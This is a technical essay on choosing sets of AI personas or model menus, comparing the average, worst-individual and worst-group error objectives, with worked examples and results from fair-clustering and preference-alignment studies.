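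Whether to discard outliers before choosing personas depends on who they are. Discarding bots or people who clicked at random removes noise, but discarding people with sincere and unusual views means their views don't count. Analysts cannot tell the two apart by distance alone. *Fair Clustering* (2024) similarly warns that analysts who treat people far from their assigned centre as anomalies can disproportionately flag one group. It would be safer to remove only records that show evidence of bad data, such as contradictory answers to repeated questions, before choosing personas.

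### Adding personas

Adding a third persona in Example A or a fourth in Example B gives every occupied position its own persona and reduces the total error to zero. In a more varied population, one more persona may not be enough to cover a neglected group. Suppose Example A also had 300 people at −10. They would be 10 away from the persona at 0, so a third persona at −10 would reduce total error by 3,000. Placing it at 30 would reduce the error by only 2,000, so the 100 people there would not get a persona until a fourth was added.

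When there are many personas and preferences vary continuously, the size-times-distance rule determines how densely to place them. Gastner and Newman, in *Optimal design of spatial distribution networks*, worked this out for public facilities such as hospitals, where the aim is to minimise people's average distance from the nearest one. Suppose preferences have two dimensions, and a region has ρ people and D personas per unit of area. A typical person's distance from the nearest persona is proportional to 1/√D, so the total error per unit of area is proportional to ρ/√D. One more persona reduces that total by an amount proportional to ρ/D^(3/2). In the best arrangement this saving is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving a persona would lower the total. Hence:

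D is proportional to ρ^(2/3)

A region eight times as densely populated as another of the same size gets only four times as many personas. The sparse region is therefore favoured if we count personas per head, since it has twice as many, but not if we measure distance, since its people are typically twice as far from the nearest persona. Gastner and Newman tested the formula by using census data to place 5,000 facilities across the mainland United States, and measured an exponent of 0.663.

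A general formula in *Optimal Riemannian quantization with an application to air traffic analysis* (2018) gives an exponent of d/(d + 1) for average error and d/(d + 2) for squared error when preferences have d dimensions. In two dimensions, squaring the error lowers the exponent from 2/3 to 1/2, which moves still more personas to sparse regions. With 40 dimensions, as in Nguyen and colleagues' political survey, the exponent for average error is 40/41, so the number of personas in a region would be almost proportional to the number of people there.

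These formulas are of little use for a menu of six personas, because they describe the limit as the number of personas grows and assume that population density changes smoothly. They can fail even for physical facilities. *Deconstructing laws of accessibility and facility distribution in cities* (2020) found no uniform law within cities. In its calculations of the best hospital locations in six cities, the exponent of 2/3 appeared for a limited number of hospitals but tended to disappear as the number increased. For a short menu, calculating the reduction in error for each group directly is more reliable.

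### Low averages and high group errors

The average error of a population is the average of its groups' errors, weighted by their sizes. If a group G makes up a share p of the population:

average error = p × (average error of G) + (1 − p) × (average error of everyone else)

In Example A this is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so the group's error is ten times the population's. Because no error is negative, the formula also sets an upper limit:

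average error of G ≤ average error of the population / p

A group that makes up half the population can have an error of at most twice the overall average, but a group that makes up 5 per cent can have an error of up to 20 times the average. A low average therefore limits the error of large groups much more tightly than that of small ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of six models on the maths test, the lowest error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with that average, a group with less than 30 per cent of the pupils could have an error of 1, although this is unlikely.

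The menu of systems devoted to honesty and autonomy is a less extreme case. Neither system is devoted to equity, so people who put equity first lose at least their margin. Their mean regret is therefore at least 0.203, nearly three times the population's 0.074. Because they are only 7.6 per cent of the population, they may contribute as little as 0.015 to that average.

Abbasi, Bhaskara and Venkatasubramanian (2020), in *Fair clustering via equitable group representations*, compared the errors for married and single customers under ordinary k-median with three centres. They drew repeated samples from a Portuguese bank's customer records, using age, account balance and the duration of a marketing call. As a benchmark, they calculated the error each group would have if all three centres served that group alone.

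| Sample | Group | Error under k-median | Error if clustered alone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 married, 150 single | Married | 596 | 569 | 5% |
| 150 married, 150 single | Single | 730 | 686 | 6% |
| 50 married, 250 single | Married | 948 | 659 | 44% |
| 50 married, 250 single | Single | 665 | 655 | 2% |

When the two groups are equal in size, sharing the centres raises error about equally for both. When married customers are a sixth of the sample, sharing raises their error by 44 per cent and barely changes the error for single customers. The overall average in that sample is about 712, much closer to the majority's error than to the minority's. These increases are measured against the error each group would have with all three centres to itself. No group can expect that, but the comparison helps separate the effect of sharing from differences in how varied the groups are. On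 US census records, a minority of women did worse than a majority of men in the same way, though the women's error rose by only 14 per cent. These are financial and demographic records, so they show that the effect occurs in real data but not how large it would be for preferences about AI. An illustration in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020) shows that squaring the errors does not solve the problem, since both k-means centres can end up close to the same group.

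Group errors can be even harder to see when a panel estimates vote shares, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two groups with reversed figures. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), two language models predicted the votes of real survey respondents in three US presidential elections. The models predicted about 85 per cent of individual votes correctly, yet the error in a demographic group's vote share reached 10 points or more. Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because the models repeated the same mistakes. Each respondent had their own simulated voter, so these errors came from simulation rather than selection, but a developer would need to measure each group's error separately to find either kind.

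## What does minimising the worst error protect, and at what cost?

Minimising the worst error protects people without naming any groups, whereas a developer who measures each group's error can check only the groups they thought to name. If everyone is within a distance of 10 of the nearest persona, no group has an average error above 10, however small the group is and however it is defined. The k-center problem is to choose the k personas that make this limit as low as possible.

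In Example A, with 450 people at position 0, 450 at 10 and 100 at 30, minimising the worst error selects the persona at 30 and either the one at 0 or the one at 10, so the small group gets a persona. In Example B, it leads to the same choice as minimising average error. Each of the two loners gets a persona, and the other ten people share one.

In Example A, the small group's persona lowers the worst error from 20 to 10 but raises the average error from 2 to 4.5.

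### Farthest-first traversal

A very simple algorithm, farthest-first traversal, comes within a factor of 2 of the lowest possible worst error:

1. Place the first persona at any person's position.
2. Find the person who is farthest from their nearest persona, and place the next persona at that person's position.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are k personas.

*Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance* (Gonzalez, 1985) introduced the algorithm for the slightly different aim of minimising the largest distance between two people in the same cluster. The algorithm is fast because it compares each person with each new persona only once. *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (Wilson, 2026) gives the proof for distances to a persona.

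Let r be the worst error when the algorithm stops, let x be a person with that error, and let OPT be the lowest worst error that any k personas can achieve. Person x is at least r from every chosen persona. At each step, the algorithm chose someone at least as far from the existing personas as x was, so each new persona was also at least r from all the earlier ones. So x and the k personas are k + 1 points that are all at least r apart.

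The best possible set has only k personas, so two of the people at those k + 1 positions must share one. Call the two people u and v and their shared persona c. Each of them is within OPT of c, so by the triangle inequality:

r ≤ d(u, v) ≤ d(u, c) + d(c, v) ≤ 2 × OPT

The algorithm sometimes does a poor job of minimising the worst error. Wilson gives the example of three people at 0, 1 and 2 who share one persona. If the algorithm starts at 0, it places the persona there and the worst error is 2, but a persona at 1 would reduce it to 1.

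The proof assumes that each persona exactly matches a person's position, but real personas only approximate those positions. Nguyen and colleagues' human-mapped variant makes a persona from each person's answers. If each persona is within ρ of its person, the worst error is at most 2 × OPT + ρ. A developer with a fixed pool can instead take the candidate nearest to each selected person. The worst error is then at most 3 × OPT, because the best set from the pool has a persona within OPT of everyone.

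The best factor for k-center has been settled since 1985, when Hochbaum and Shmoys proved in *A Best Possible Heuristic for the k-Center Problem* that no polynomial-time algorithm has a factor below 2 unless P = NP. Suppose linked people in a network are at a distance of 1 and all other pairs are at a distance of 2. These distances obey the triangle inequality, since any detour has a length of at least 2. The lowest worst error is 1 if k people can be chosen so that everyone else is linked to at least one of them, and 2 otherwise. An algorithm with a factor below 2 would have to find those k people whenever they exist, which is the NP-hard dominating set problem. Gonzalez proved the same limit for the version with distances inside clusters, even for straight-line distances between points with only three coordinates.

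For very large populations, Wilson speeds up the traversal by thinning the data first. The method goes through the points in order and keeps one only if it is more than δ from every point already kept. Running farthest-first traversal on the kept points then gives a worst error of at most 2 × OPT + δ. On a data set of five million points, keeping about 2 per cent made the traversal itself about 56 times faster and raised the worst error by 3 to 7 per cent. A random sample of the same size would be less suitable because it would miss any given outlier 98 per cent of the time.

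### What one person can claim

The worst error depends only on which positions people occupy, not how many people are at each. Suppose Example A had one person at position 30 instead of 100 people. The k-center rule would choose the same personas, leaving 450 people at a distance of 10 to spare one person a distance of 20. The total error would be 4,500, compared with 20 under the average-error rule. This might be acceptable if a persona at a distance of 20 were dangerous or useless to that person, but few differences in taste are that serious.

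Minimising the worst error can also give a persona to someone whose preferences were mismeasured. Suppose a survey has 40 yes-or-no questions, and the distance between two people is the number of questions on which they differ. Someone who clicks at random will differ from everyone else on about 20 questions, including from other people who click at random. If sincere respondents never differ on more than ten questions, and nine of 10,000 respondents are careless, farthest-first traversal would probably start with a sincere person and then pick the nine careless ones, giving them nine of the ten personas. Under average error, a careless respondent would get a persona only if that reduced the total error more than giving the persona to a real group.

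The rule also gives little guidance about anyone except the worst-off person. Suppose one user's nearest candidate in the pool is 50 away. Every set that includes this candidate and keeps everyone else within 50 then counts as optimal, even if a thousand people have errors of 49 that a different choice of the other personas would reduce to zero. Breaking ties by lowest average error would solve this particular problem. Minimising error for the worst-off named group, rather than the worst-off individual, would stop a single record from deciding the result.

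One practical advantage of ignoring group sizes is that the developer doesn't need to know them. The developer can apply the rule to every preference people might have, even before anyone has used the product. Two recent systems take this approach, one for menus and one for simulated people.

### A model for every weighting

Kim and colleagues call the algorithm behind their menu of models PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs). It starts with several reward functions, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and describes each possible user by a set of weights that add up to 1. A model's score for that user is its weighted average reward, minus an optional penalty for departing from the original model. The counterpart of representation error is the shortfall, which is how far the best model on the menu scores below a model trained for those weights alone. PALM's menu satisfies the following condition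 for every possible weighting:

best score on the menu ≥ (1 − ε) × best possible score − δ

The k-center problem minimises the worst error for a fixed number of personas, whereas PALM fixes the tolerances ε and δ and lets the number of models vary.

PALM first replaces the infinitely many weightings with a finite grid. An evenly spaced grid works badly for people with one dominant concern. With steps of 0.1, it might represent someone at (0.95, 0.05) by (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Steps proportional to the weight avoid this but shrink without limit near zero, so PALM uses them only down to a minimum weight and then jumps to zero.

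In an experiment with two rewards, the smaller weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 or 1 times the larger. Either reward could have the larger weight, and the equal weighting counts once, so the grid had 13 points. A grid with m permitted values and d rewards has m^d − (m − 1)^d points, so 16 values and four rewards give 14,911 points.

Training a model for every grid point would take too much computation, so PALM uses what Kim and colleagues call a lazy search. For each point, it records the best score of any model trained so far and an upper limit on what a new model could score. If the two are close enough, PALM doesn't train a model for that point. Among the remaining points, it trains a model for the one with the largest possible shortfall, much as farthest-first traversal picks the worst-served person.

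PALM can calculate an upper limit on the score at a given weighting without training a new model, because a model's score at a mixture of two weightings is the same mixture of its scores at each. Suppose the best possible score is 0.8 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.6 with all the weight on harmlessness. Then no model can score above 0.7, the average of the two, with equal weights. If an existing model scores 0.68 with equal weights, a new one could gain at most 0.02.

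The last step, pruning, removes redundant models. PALM repeatedly keeps the model that adequately serves the most grid points not yet served by a kept model, and stops when every point is served.

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the menu. If μ controls the proportional steps and α is the minimum weight:

number of models ≤ d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this limit is 556 models for two rewards and about 232,000 for three. It is so large because it counts grid points, and one model can serve many of them equally well. In practice, PALM kept no more than six models. The guarantee is loose at these settings, permitting a shortfall of 20 per cent of the best possible score plus 6 per cent (for two rewards) or 9 per cent (for three) of the largest total reward, even without a penalty for departing from the original model.

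The table gives the largest menu for each of four tasks. The last three columns show the worst shortfall, as a percentage of the best possible score, for PALM and for menus of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights.

| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Models built | Models kept | PALM | Even | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM (maths problems) | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
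| Safety Alignment | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Helpful Assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

PALM's lead was less consistent for small menus. With two models on Safety Alignment, its worst shortfall was 5.4 per cent, about the same as for even spacing. PALM also builds more models than it keeps, while the other two methods build only as many as they need, so Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid. For three models on the maths task, the worst shortfall in the same training runs was 3.3 per cent with the even grid and 2.2 per cent with PALM's grid, so PALM's grid itself seems to help.

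They also replaced the pruning step with k-center clustering, which increased the worst shortfall from 3.5 to 30.4 per cent with three models on Helpful Assistants. A k-center algorithm minimises whatever distance the developer gives it, and that distance can be a poor measure of the reward a user loses.

These experiments tested between 20 and 200 randomly drawn weightings for each task, none from a real person. The guarantee covers every weighting, so it protects people nobody has surveyed, including minorities of any size. But some models may then serve weightings that nobody has. If every user gave helpfulness between 60 and 70 per cent of the weight, a few models within that range would serve them better than a set spread across all possible weightings.

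The guarantee also applies only to preferences that a weighted sum of the chosen rewards can express. Two people might both give harmlessness a weight of 0.5 but disagree about what is harmful, and PALM would still give them the same model. If the harmlessness reward reflects the majority's judgement, the minority's measured shortfall could be zero even though the model regularly offends them. Weights also cannot be negative, so they can't express a dislike of something that a reward encourages, such as humour.

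For HelpSteer, Kim and colleagues built their menus using four of the 19 available rewards, chosen to overlap as little as possible. When they tested the three-model menu on weightings of all 19, the worst shortfall rose only from 14.2 to 16.7 per cent. The four rewards were probably reasonable proxies for the other 15, but the result is not evidence about values that none of the 19 measures.

### Personas that span a range of traits

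In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim with simulated people. They argue that a panel designed to match the population will contain few unusual users, even though these users often expose a product's most serious failures. They therefore want personas to span the whole range of possible traits, opinions and preferences, which they call support coverage.

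Their generator is a program that takes a description of a setting, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", the traits on which people might differ, and the number of personas required. A language model first writes a short profile of each persona, one at a time, deciding how high or low the persona should be on each trait. It then expands all the profiles into full descriptions at the same time. To measure where each persona actually falls on the traits, the researchers have a language model play the persona and answer a questionnaire on a five-point scale, then average its answers for each trait.

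AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve programs by trial and selection, revised the generator's code over 500 rounds. It worked with 40 questionnaires, and the researchers held back another ten for the final test. The questionnaires covered subjects as different as jobs lost to AI in 2035 and the morale of Greek soldiers in the Trojan War.

The search rewarded six measures of diversity, including coverage and dispersion. Coverage is the share of randomly chosen points in the trait space that lie within a set distance of a persona. Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region. This is the worst error over possible combinations of traits instead of over people, so minimising it is a k-center problem.

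With 25 personas on the ten test questionnaires, the best evolved generator had a coverage of 82 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the best alternative. Its dispersion was only slightly better, at 2.68 against 2.76, and still leaves a large region without personas. If three traits each run from 1 to 5, 27 personas in a regular 3 × 3 × 3 grid would leave no point more than about 1.15 from a persona. The evolved generator is therefore much better at spreading personas out than at filling the emptiest region, although some empty regions may be combinations of traits that few real people have.

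Paglieri and colleagues then gave the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search, to 100 personas from each method and compared their answers with those of 1,000 real people. They measured how many personas fell within the range of the human answers, how much of the human distribution the personas covered, and how far the two distributions diverged (KL divergence, where lower is better).

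| Method | Personas within human range | Human distribution covered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Generator rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 to increase diversity | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas, based on US demographic statistics | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Concordia generator, which invents formative memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
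| A name and nothing else | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved personas are mostly believable. Besides the 98 per cent within the human range, three language models judged between 93.0 and 99.2 per cent of a separate set of 1,000 personas to be realistic. Their coverage is less impressive in absolute terms. A separate sample of real people covered 91.1 per cent of the human distribution by the same measure, so the personas miss much more than chance would explain.

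### Coverage against density

The evolved generator had both the widest coverage and the closest match to the human distribution. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that the two aims do not conflict. They add that if a set covers the full range, one can always resample it to match any particular population.

Their comparison supports the narrower conclusion that both measures improve together at first. The other methods suffer from mode collapse, in which a language model gives nearly every persona the same agreeable, stereotypical character. Spreading out such a tight cluster brings it closer to any varied population, but the two measures may not keep improving together. Human personalities are spread unevenly across the trait space, so a generator that filled it evenly would match them less well. The 2 per cent of evolved personas outside the human range may be an early sign of this, since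 no other method produced any.

With a fixed number of personas, minimising the worst error can conflict with matching the population's proportions. Suppose 90 per cent of people are spread evenly between 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other 10 per cent are spread evenly over the rest. Ten personas at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5 would leave nobody more than 0.5 from a persona. But only two of them would be between 4 and 6, so if each had an equal vote, the panel would place 20 per cent of people in that range instead of 90. A panel that matched the population would have nine personas between 4 and 6 and one elsewhere, so people at one or both ends of the scale would be about 4 from the nearest persona.

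Weights can correct the evenly spaced panel. If the two middle personas get 45 per cent of the vote each and the other eight get 1.25 per cent each, every part of the scale has the right share. But the developer must know the true distribution to set these weights, and coverage was supposed to work without that data. Weighting also makes the panel much less informative. Its effective size, commonly estimated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, falls from ten personas to about 2.5.

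A generator can easily produce thousands of personas, so Paglieri and colleagues are right that a research firm can resample from a large pool and lose little precision, provided that the pool covers the full range of people. If a pool covers only about 63 per cent of the human distribution, resampling cannot supply the missing people and would give their weight to the nearest personas. Resampling also doesn't help with a menu of six personas, where each one added for a rare preference leaves one fewer place for common preferences.

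Coverage is most clearly the right aim when a developer wants to find out what could go wrong, because one persona can reveal a problem regardless of how many people share it. Paglieri and colleagues tested this with two imaginary products, a meal-delivery app and an assistant for people moving to London. Groups of 25 personas reacted to each product's default plan, and a language model listed the problems they raised.

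The evolved personas found 76.9 per cent of the listed problems with the meal app and 78.9 per cent of those with the London moving assistant. The problems included older customers' need to order by landline and visa dates that clashed with school enrolment. Claude's rewritten generator found 73.8 and 73.7 per cent, though the difference for the meal app was within the margin of error. Nemotron Personas, designed to resemble the US population, found 70.5 per cent of the meal app's problems but only 53.5 per cent of the moving assistant's. Each product's list contained only problems that at least one method had found, so these percentages overstate the share of all possible problems.

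## Can named groups be protected directly?

A developer who knows which groups matter can list them and score a persona set by how badly it serves the worst-off one. The worst-group error is the largest of the groups' average errors:

worst-group error = max(average error of group 1, …, average error of group m)

In Example A, suppose the listed groups are the 450 people at position 0, the 450 at 10 and the 100 at 30. Personas at 0 and 10 give these groups average errors of 0, 0 and 20. Personas at 0 and 30 give them 0, 10 and 0, which lowers the worst-group error from 20 to 10. The small group therefore gets a persona, and would get one even if it had only ten members, because every listed group counts equally.

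Minimising the worst error (k-center) leads to the same choice here, but it is much more sensitive to outliers. If we add one person to the first group, far to the right at position D, and a persona that fits that person exactly, minimising the worst error gives the outlier one of the two personas once D exceeds 50. Under average error, D must exceed 4,510. Under worst-group error, it must exceed 9,050, because the outlier is only one of 451 people in the group's average. An outlier in a listed group of five would have far more influence.

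The list of groups therefore matters a great deal. Goyal and Jaiswal (2021) point out in *Tight FPT Approximation for Socially Fair Clustering* that putting everyone in a single group gives the k-median problem, which minimizes average error, while putting each person in a separate group means minimizing the largest individual error.

In much of the literature on fair clustering, the goal is instead balance, meaning that every cluster contains the groups in roughly the same proportions as the population. Balance makes sense when each cluster receives some benefit, such as a loan offer, but it does not ensure that anyone is close to their representative. Abbasi and colleagues compare it to "cracking", a form of gerrymandering that spreads one party's voters across districts so that they are outnumbered in all of them.

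### Equalising the errors of two groups

Abbasi and colleagues proposed minimising worst-group error in 2020. Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala did so independently in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*, using squared distances. The standard k-means method assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its people, and repeats. Their algorithm, Fair-Lloyd, changes the second step by moving the centres to minimise the larger of the two groups' average errors.

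This step is easy for two groups. Within a cluster, the best centre lies on the line between the two groups' means, since any point off the line is farther from both means than the closest point on it. A single number, the weight given to the first group, then determines the position of every centre. The algorithm adjusts this weight until the two groups' errors are equal or the centres reach one group's means.

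For example, one persona might serve 900 people at position 0 and 100 at position 10. Ordinary k-means puts it at 1, where the squared error is 1 for each person in the large group and 81 for each person in the small one. Fair-Lloyd puts it at 5, where everyone's squared error is 25, but this raises the population's average from 9 to 25.

The cost was much lower on real data:

| Data | Groups | Largest gap under ordinary k-means | Largest rise in overall error under Fair-Lloyd |
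|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 census records) | Women and men | 15% | 2.2% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (13,232 celebrity photos) | Women and men | 11% | 4.1% |
| Credit (30,000 customer records) | Less and more educated | 12% | 0.3% |

Fair-Lloyd reduced these gaps to 1 per cent or less and took 4 to 8 per cent longer to run. Among five racial groups in the census data, ordinary k-means gave Asian and Pacific Islander people an average error up to four times that of white people. Fair-Lloyd equalised the five groups' errors too, but only when there were enough clusters. It probably required little sacrifice because the groups overlap so much in these records. Groups that want opposite things from an AI system would be more like the 900 and the 100.

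Equal errors are not always a sensible aim. If the 100 people in the example were scattered around position 10 with a variance of 20, Fair-Lloyd would move the persona to 6, raising the large group's error to 36, because the small group disagrees more among itself. Abbasi and colleagues therefore also define a relative error:

relative error of a group = its error with the shared personas / its error if all k personas served it alone

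In the evenly split sample of bank customers described earlier, minimising the worst absolute error would favour the single customers because they vary more, although sharing personas raised both groups' errors by about the same percentage. But relative error doesn't work for groups whose members agree. In Example A, each group would have zero error with its own personas, so any other error is infinitely worse in relative terms. Subtracting the two errors instead of dividing them avoids this. For a menu, absolute error is easier to defend if distance measures harm, since a badly served user is no better off when the rest of the group is also hard to serve.

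### How good are the algorithms?

The simplest method is to give each person a weight of 1 divided by the size of their group, then run an ordinary k-median algorithm. This minimises the sum of the groups' average errors. In Example A, that sum is 20 with personas at 0 and 10 but only 10 with personas at 0 and 30, so the small group gets its persona.

The sum of group errors can be low even when one group is served badly. Errors of 0, 0 and 20 have a lower sum than 9, 9 and 9, though the worst error is more than twice as large. With m groups, the sum can be up to m times the largest error, so an algorithm with an approximation factor of c for k-median has a factor of m × c for worst-group error. The factor of 1.74 from OpenAI's k-median result becomes about 3.5 for two groups and 17 for ten.

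A compromise is to raise each group's average error to a power p before adding the results. *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering* (2022) describes this as a generalisation of worst-group error. A higher p gives more priority to the worst-off group. Squaring (p = 2) is enough to reverse the choice in this example, since 20² = 400 exceeds 3 × 9² = 243.

Abbasi and colleagues tried to improve on the factor of m by first solving an easier problem that allows fractions of a persona, but they found a case where this doesn't help. Suppose there are m groups of one person each, all a distance D apart, and m − 1 personas. The easier problem allows a fraction (1 − 1/m) of a persona at each position, which gives everyone an error of only D/m. With whole personas, someone must have an error of D, which is m times as large. Allowing extra personas removes this difficulty. Their algorithm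 uses up to k/(1 − ε) personas and has a factor of 2/ε, so twice as many personas would guarantee a worst-group error at most four times the best possible with k.

Makarychev and Vakilian (2021), in *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering*, found a method that uses no more than k personas. They add a rule that nobody may use all or part of a persona that is too far away for the target error. If the target in the example is D/m and m is greater than 2, the rule prevents people from using fractions of a persona at someone else's position, so m − 1 personas are clearly too few. Their approximation factor is proportional to log m / log log m, which grows very slowly with the number of groups, m.

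Goyal and Jaiswal achieve a factor of 3 + ε for any number of groups, but their algorithm takes much longer as k increases. It first finds a larger set of personas whose worst-group error is at most slightly above the lowest possible with k personas, then tries every choice of k personas from that set. Suppose a person is at distance a from their persona in the best set of k and b from the nearest persona in the larger set. Their persona in the best set is then at most a + b from its nearest persona in the larger set, so replacing it with that one leaves the person at most a + (a + b) = 2a + b away. Averaged over any group, a is at most the lowest possible worst-group error and b is at most slightly more, which gives the factor of 3 + ε.

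The same approach is practical when there are few candidate personas. A developer choosing five personas from a shortlist of 30 has only 142,506 sets to compare, and can find the best one exactly.

### Which limits survive the events of October 2026?

Some proofs that these factors cannot be improved rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n variables, three in each clause, can be true. ETH is the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time, roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate algorithm that an internal Claude model had found that month.

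| Limit for worst-group error | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm has a factor that grows more slowly than log m / log log m | Some problem in NP takes more than 2^(n^δ) steps, for some δ above 0 | Stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm has a factor below 3 for every list of groups | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No factor below 3, even if running time can grow arbitrarily fast with k (but more slowly than n^k with n) | Gap-ETH | Proof no longer applies |
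| No factor below 1 + 2/e under a similar time limit, even for one group | Gap-ETH | Proof no longer applies |
| No exact algorithm whose running time is any function of k times a fixed power of n | W[2] ≠ FPT | Stands |

The new algorithm is too slow to overturn the limit in the first row, which Makarychev and Vakilian attribute to a 2014 paper by Bhattacharya and others. To refute the assumption behind that limit, an algorithm would need to run in 2^(n^δ) steps for every δ above zero, but the new one takes more than 2^(n^0.99) steps for large n.

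Gap-ETH is a stronger version of ETH, in which exponential time is needed even to distinguish formulas that can be true from those in which some fixed share of clauses always fails. An algorithm that solves 3-SAT exactly can also make this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false too. Goyal and Jaiswal's proof that their factor of 3 is the best possible when k is small relies on Gap-ETH, so it no longer holds.

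Most of that limit still holds if W[2] ≠ FPT, an assumption that the refutation leaves open. Suppose each person is a separate group, at a distance of 1 from the personas that suit them and 3 from the others. An algorithm with a factor below 3 could then determine whether some set of k personas includes one that suits each person. This is the set cover problem, which has no exact algorithm with a running time of the kind in the last row if W[2] ≠ FPT. Goyal and Jaiswal's algorithm has a running time of that kind, so under this assumption its factor is still essentially the best possible.

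This doesn't change what a developer can compute. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

### Giving groups priority in training

Two methods from 2024 also apply worst-group objectives to training language models. MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward models from people with different preferences, then trains a language model to raise the lowest group's reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization uses no reward models and instead gives more weight to whichever groups have the highest training loss.

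Both methods train a single model, so they can only find a better compromise. If Example A allowed only one persona and included a candidate at position 15, minimising worst-group error would select that candidate. The three groups would then have errors of 15, 5 and 15, so none of them would get what they want.

A group can also lose out before training begins if the developer has poor data about its preferences. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who uses a small model to predict which of two answers each person would prefer, and can afford to ask people directly about only 20 per cent of the comparisons. Their method, WAPA, decides which answers to buy. It describes each person by a written profile and scores the data about them as 1 minus the mean squared error of the predictions, with no error for questions the person has answered.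 The value of asking one more question is approximately:

expected reduction in error × the person's priority × (current score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer can give a chosen group higher priority, and can lower ρ to favour people whose preferences the model predicts badly. With ρ = −5, the same reduction in error counts almost twice as much for someone with a score of 0.75 as for someone with 0.9. The true preferences are unknown in advance, so WAPA estimates the errors by comparing the small model's predictions with those of three larger models.

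At each step, WAPA selects the most valuable question and updates the score of the person who answers it. Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy method maximises the estimated objective exactly. Greedy persona selection lacks this guarantee because one persona affects many people's errors, whereas each answer in WAPA improves the data about only one person.

The table shows percentage scores for profiles in the African part of Roleplay, a collection of synthetic preferences. The priority group is a random 10 per cent of the profiles.

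| Method | Everyone | Worst-served 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random questions | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal priority, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double priority for the group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The priority group gained 4 points with little loss to everyone else. With double priority but ρ = 1, the group gained 9 to 10 points across the four main collections. However, it used over a third of the questions and left less help for badly served people outside the group. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced that harm because the group's members became less urgent as their scores improved.

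These priorities mattered much less after training. Changing them moved each measure by at most 0.13 points for people whose profiles were in the training data. By comparison, in the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, models trained on WAPA's data predicted preferences better than models trained on randomly chosen answers by at least 0.37 points. The priorities may have mattered less because members of a random group have no particular preferences in common, so what a model learns about one member does little to help it predict the others. A group with shared preferences would be a better test.

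Another approach is to stop combining the groups' preferences at all. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons between answers. Twenty raters preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The researchers grouped the raters by the answers they chose, without using the true labels, and trained a separate reward model for each of the three resulting clusters. They then measured how often the models agreed with each true group:

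| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

All three groups did better with separate models, but the narrower gap between them is weak evidence of greater fairness. The group that did best with one model did worst with separate ones. Only a quarter of the raters were used for testing, or about 80 comparisons per group, so a 6-point change in the gap could easily be chance. The other two groups' gains of 28 and 33 points are too large to be chance. Gopinadh and colleagues call Mode 1 the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment shows the harm of averaging conflicting preferences rather than the harm of being outnumbered.

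### Who makes the list?

The main objection to worst-group error is that someone must decide which groups to list, and a group nobody thought of gets no protection. Developers usually have demographic labels, but people with the same preferences often differ in age, sex and ethnicity.

Suppose the developer of Example A lists two age groups of 500 people, and each contains half of the people at every position. With personas at 0 and 10, each age group has 50 members who are 20 away from the nearest persona, so its average error is 2. With personas at 0 and 30, each has 225 members who are 10 away, so its average error is 4.5. The rule therefore chooses the personas at 0 and 10, as average error does, and the 100 people at 30 are still 20 away from the nearest persona.

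Labels can help even if they match preferences imperfectly. Suppose everyone belongs to one of two listed groups. All 100 people at 30 are in the first group, and the rest of each group is evenly divided between 0 and 10. The 100 then get a persona if they make up more than a quarter of their group. A developer should check how closely demographic labels match preferences about AI before relying on them.

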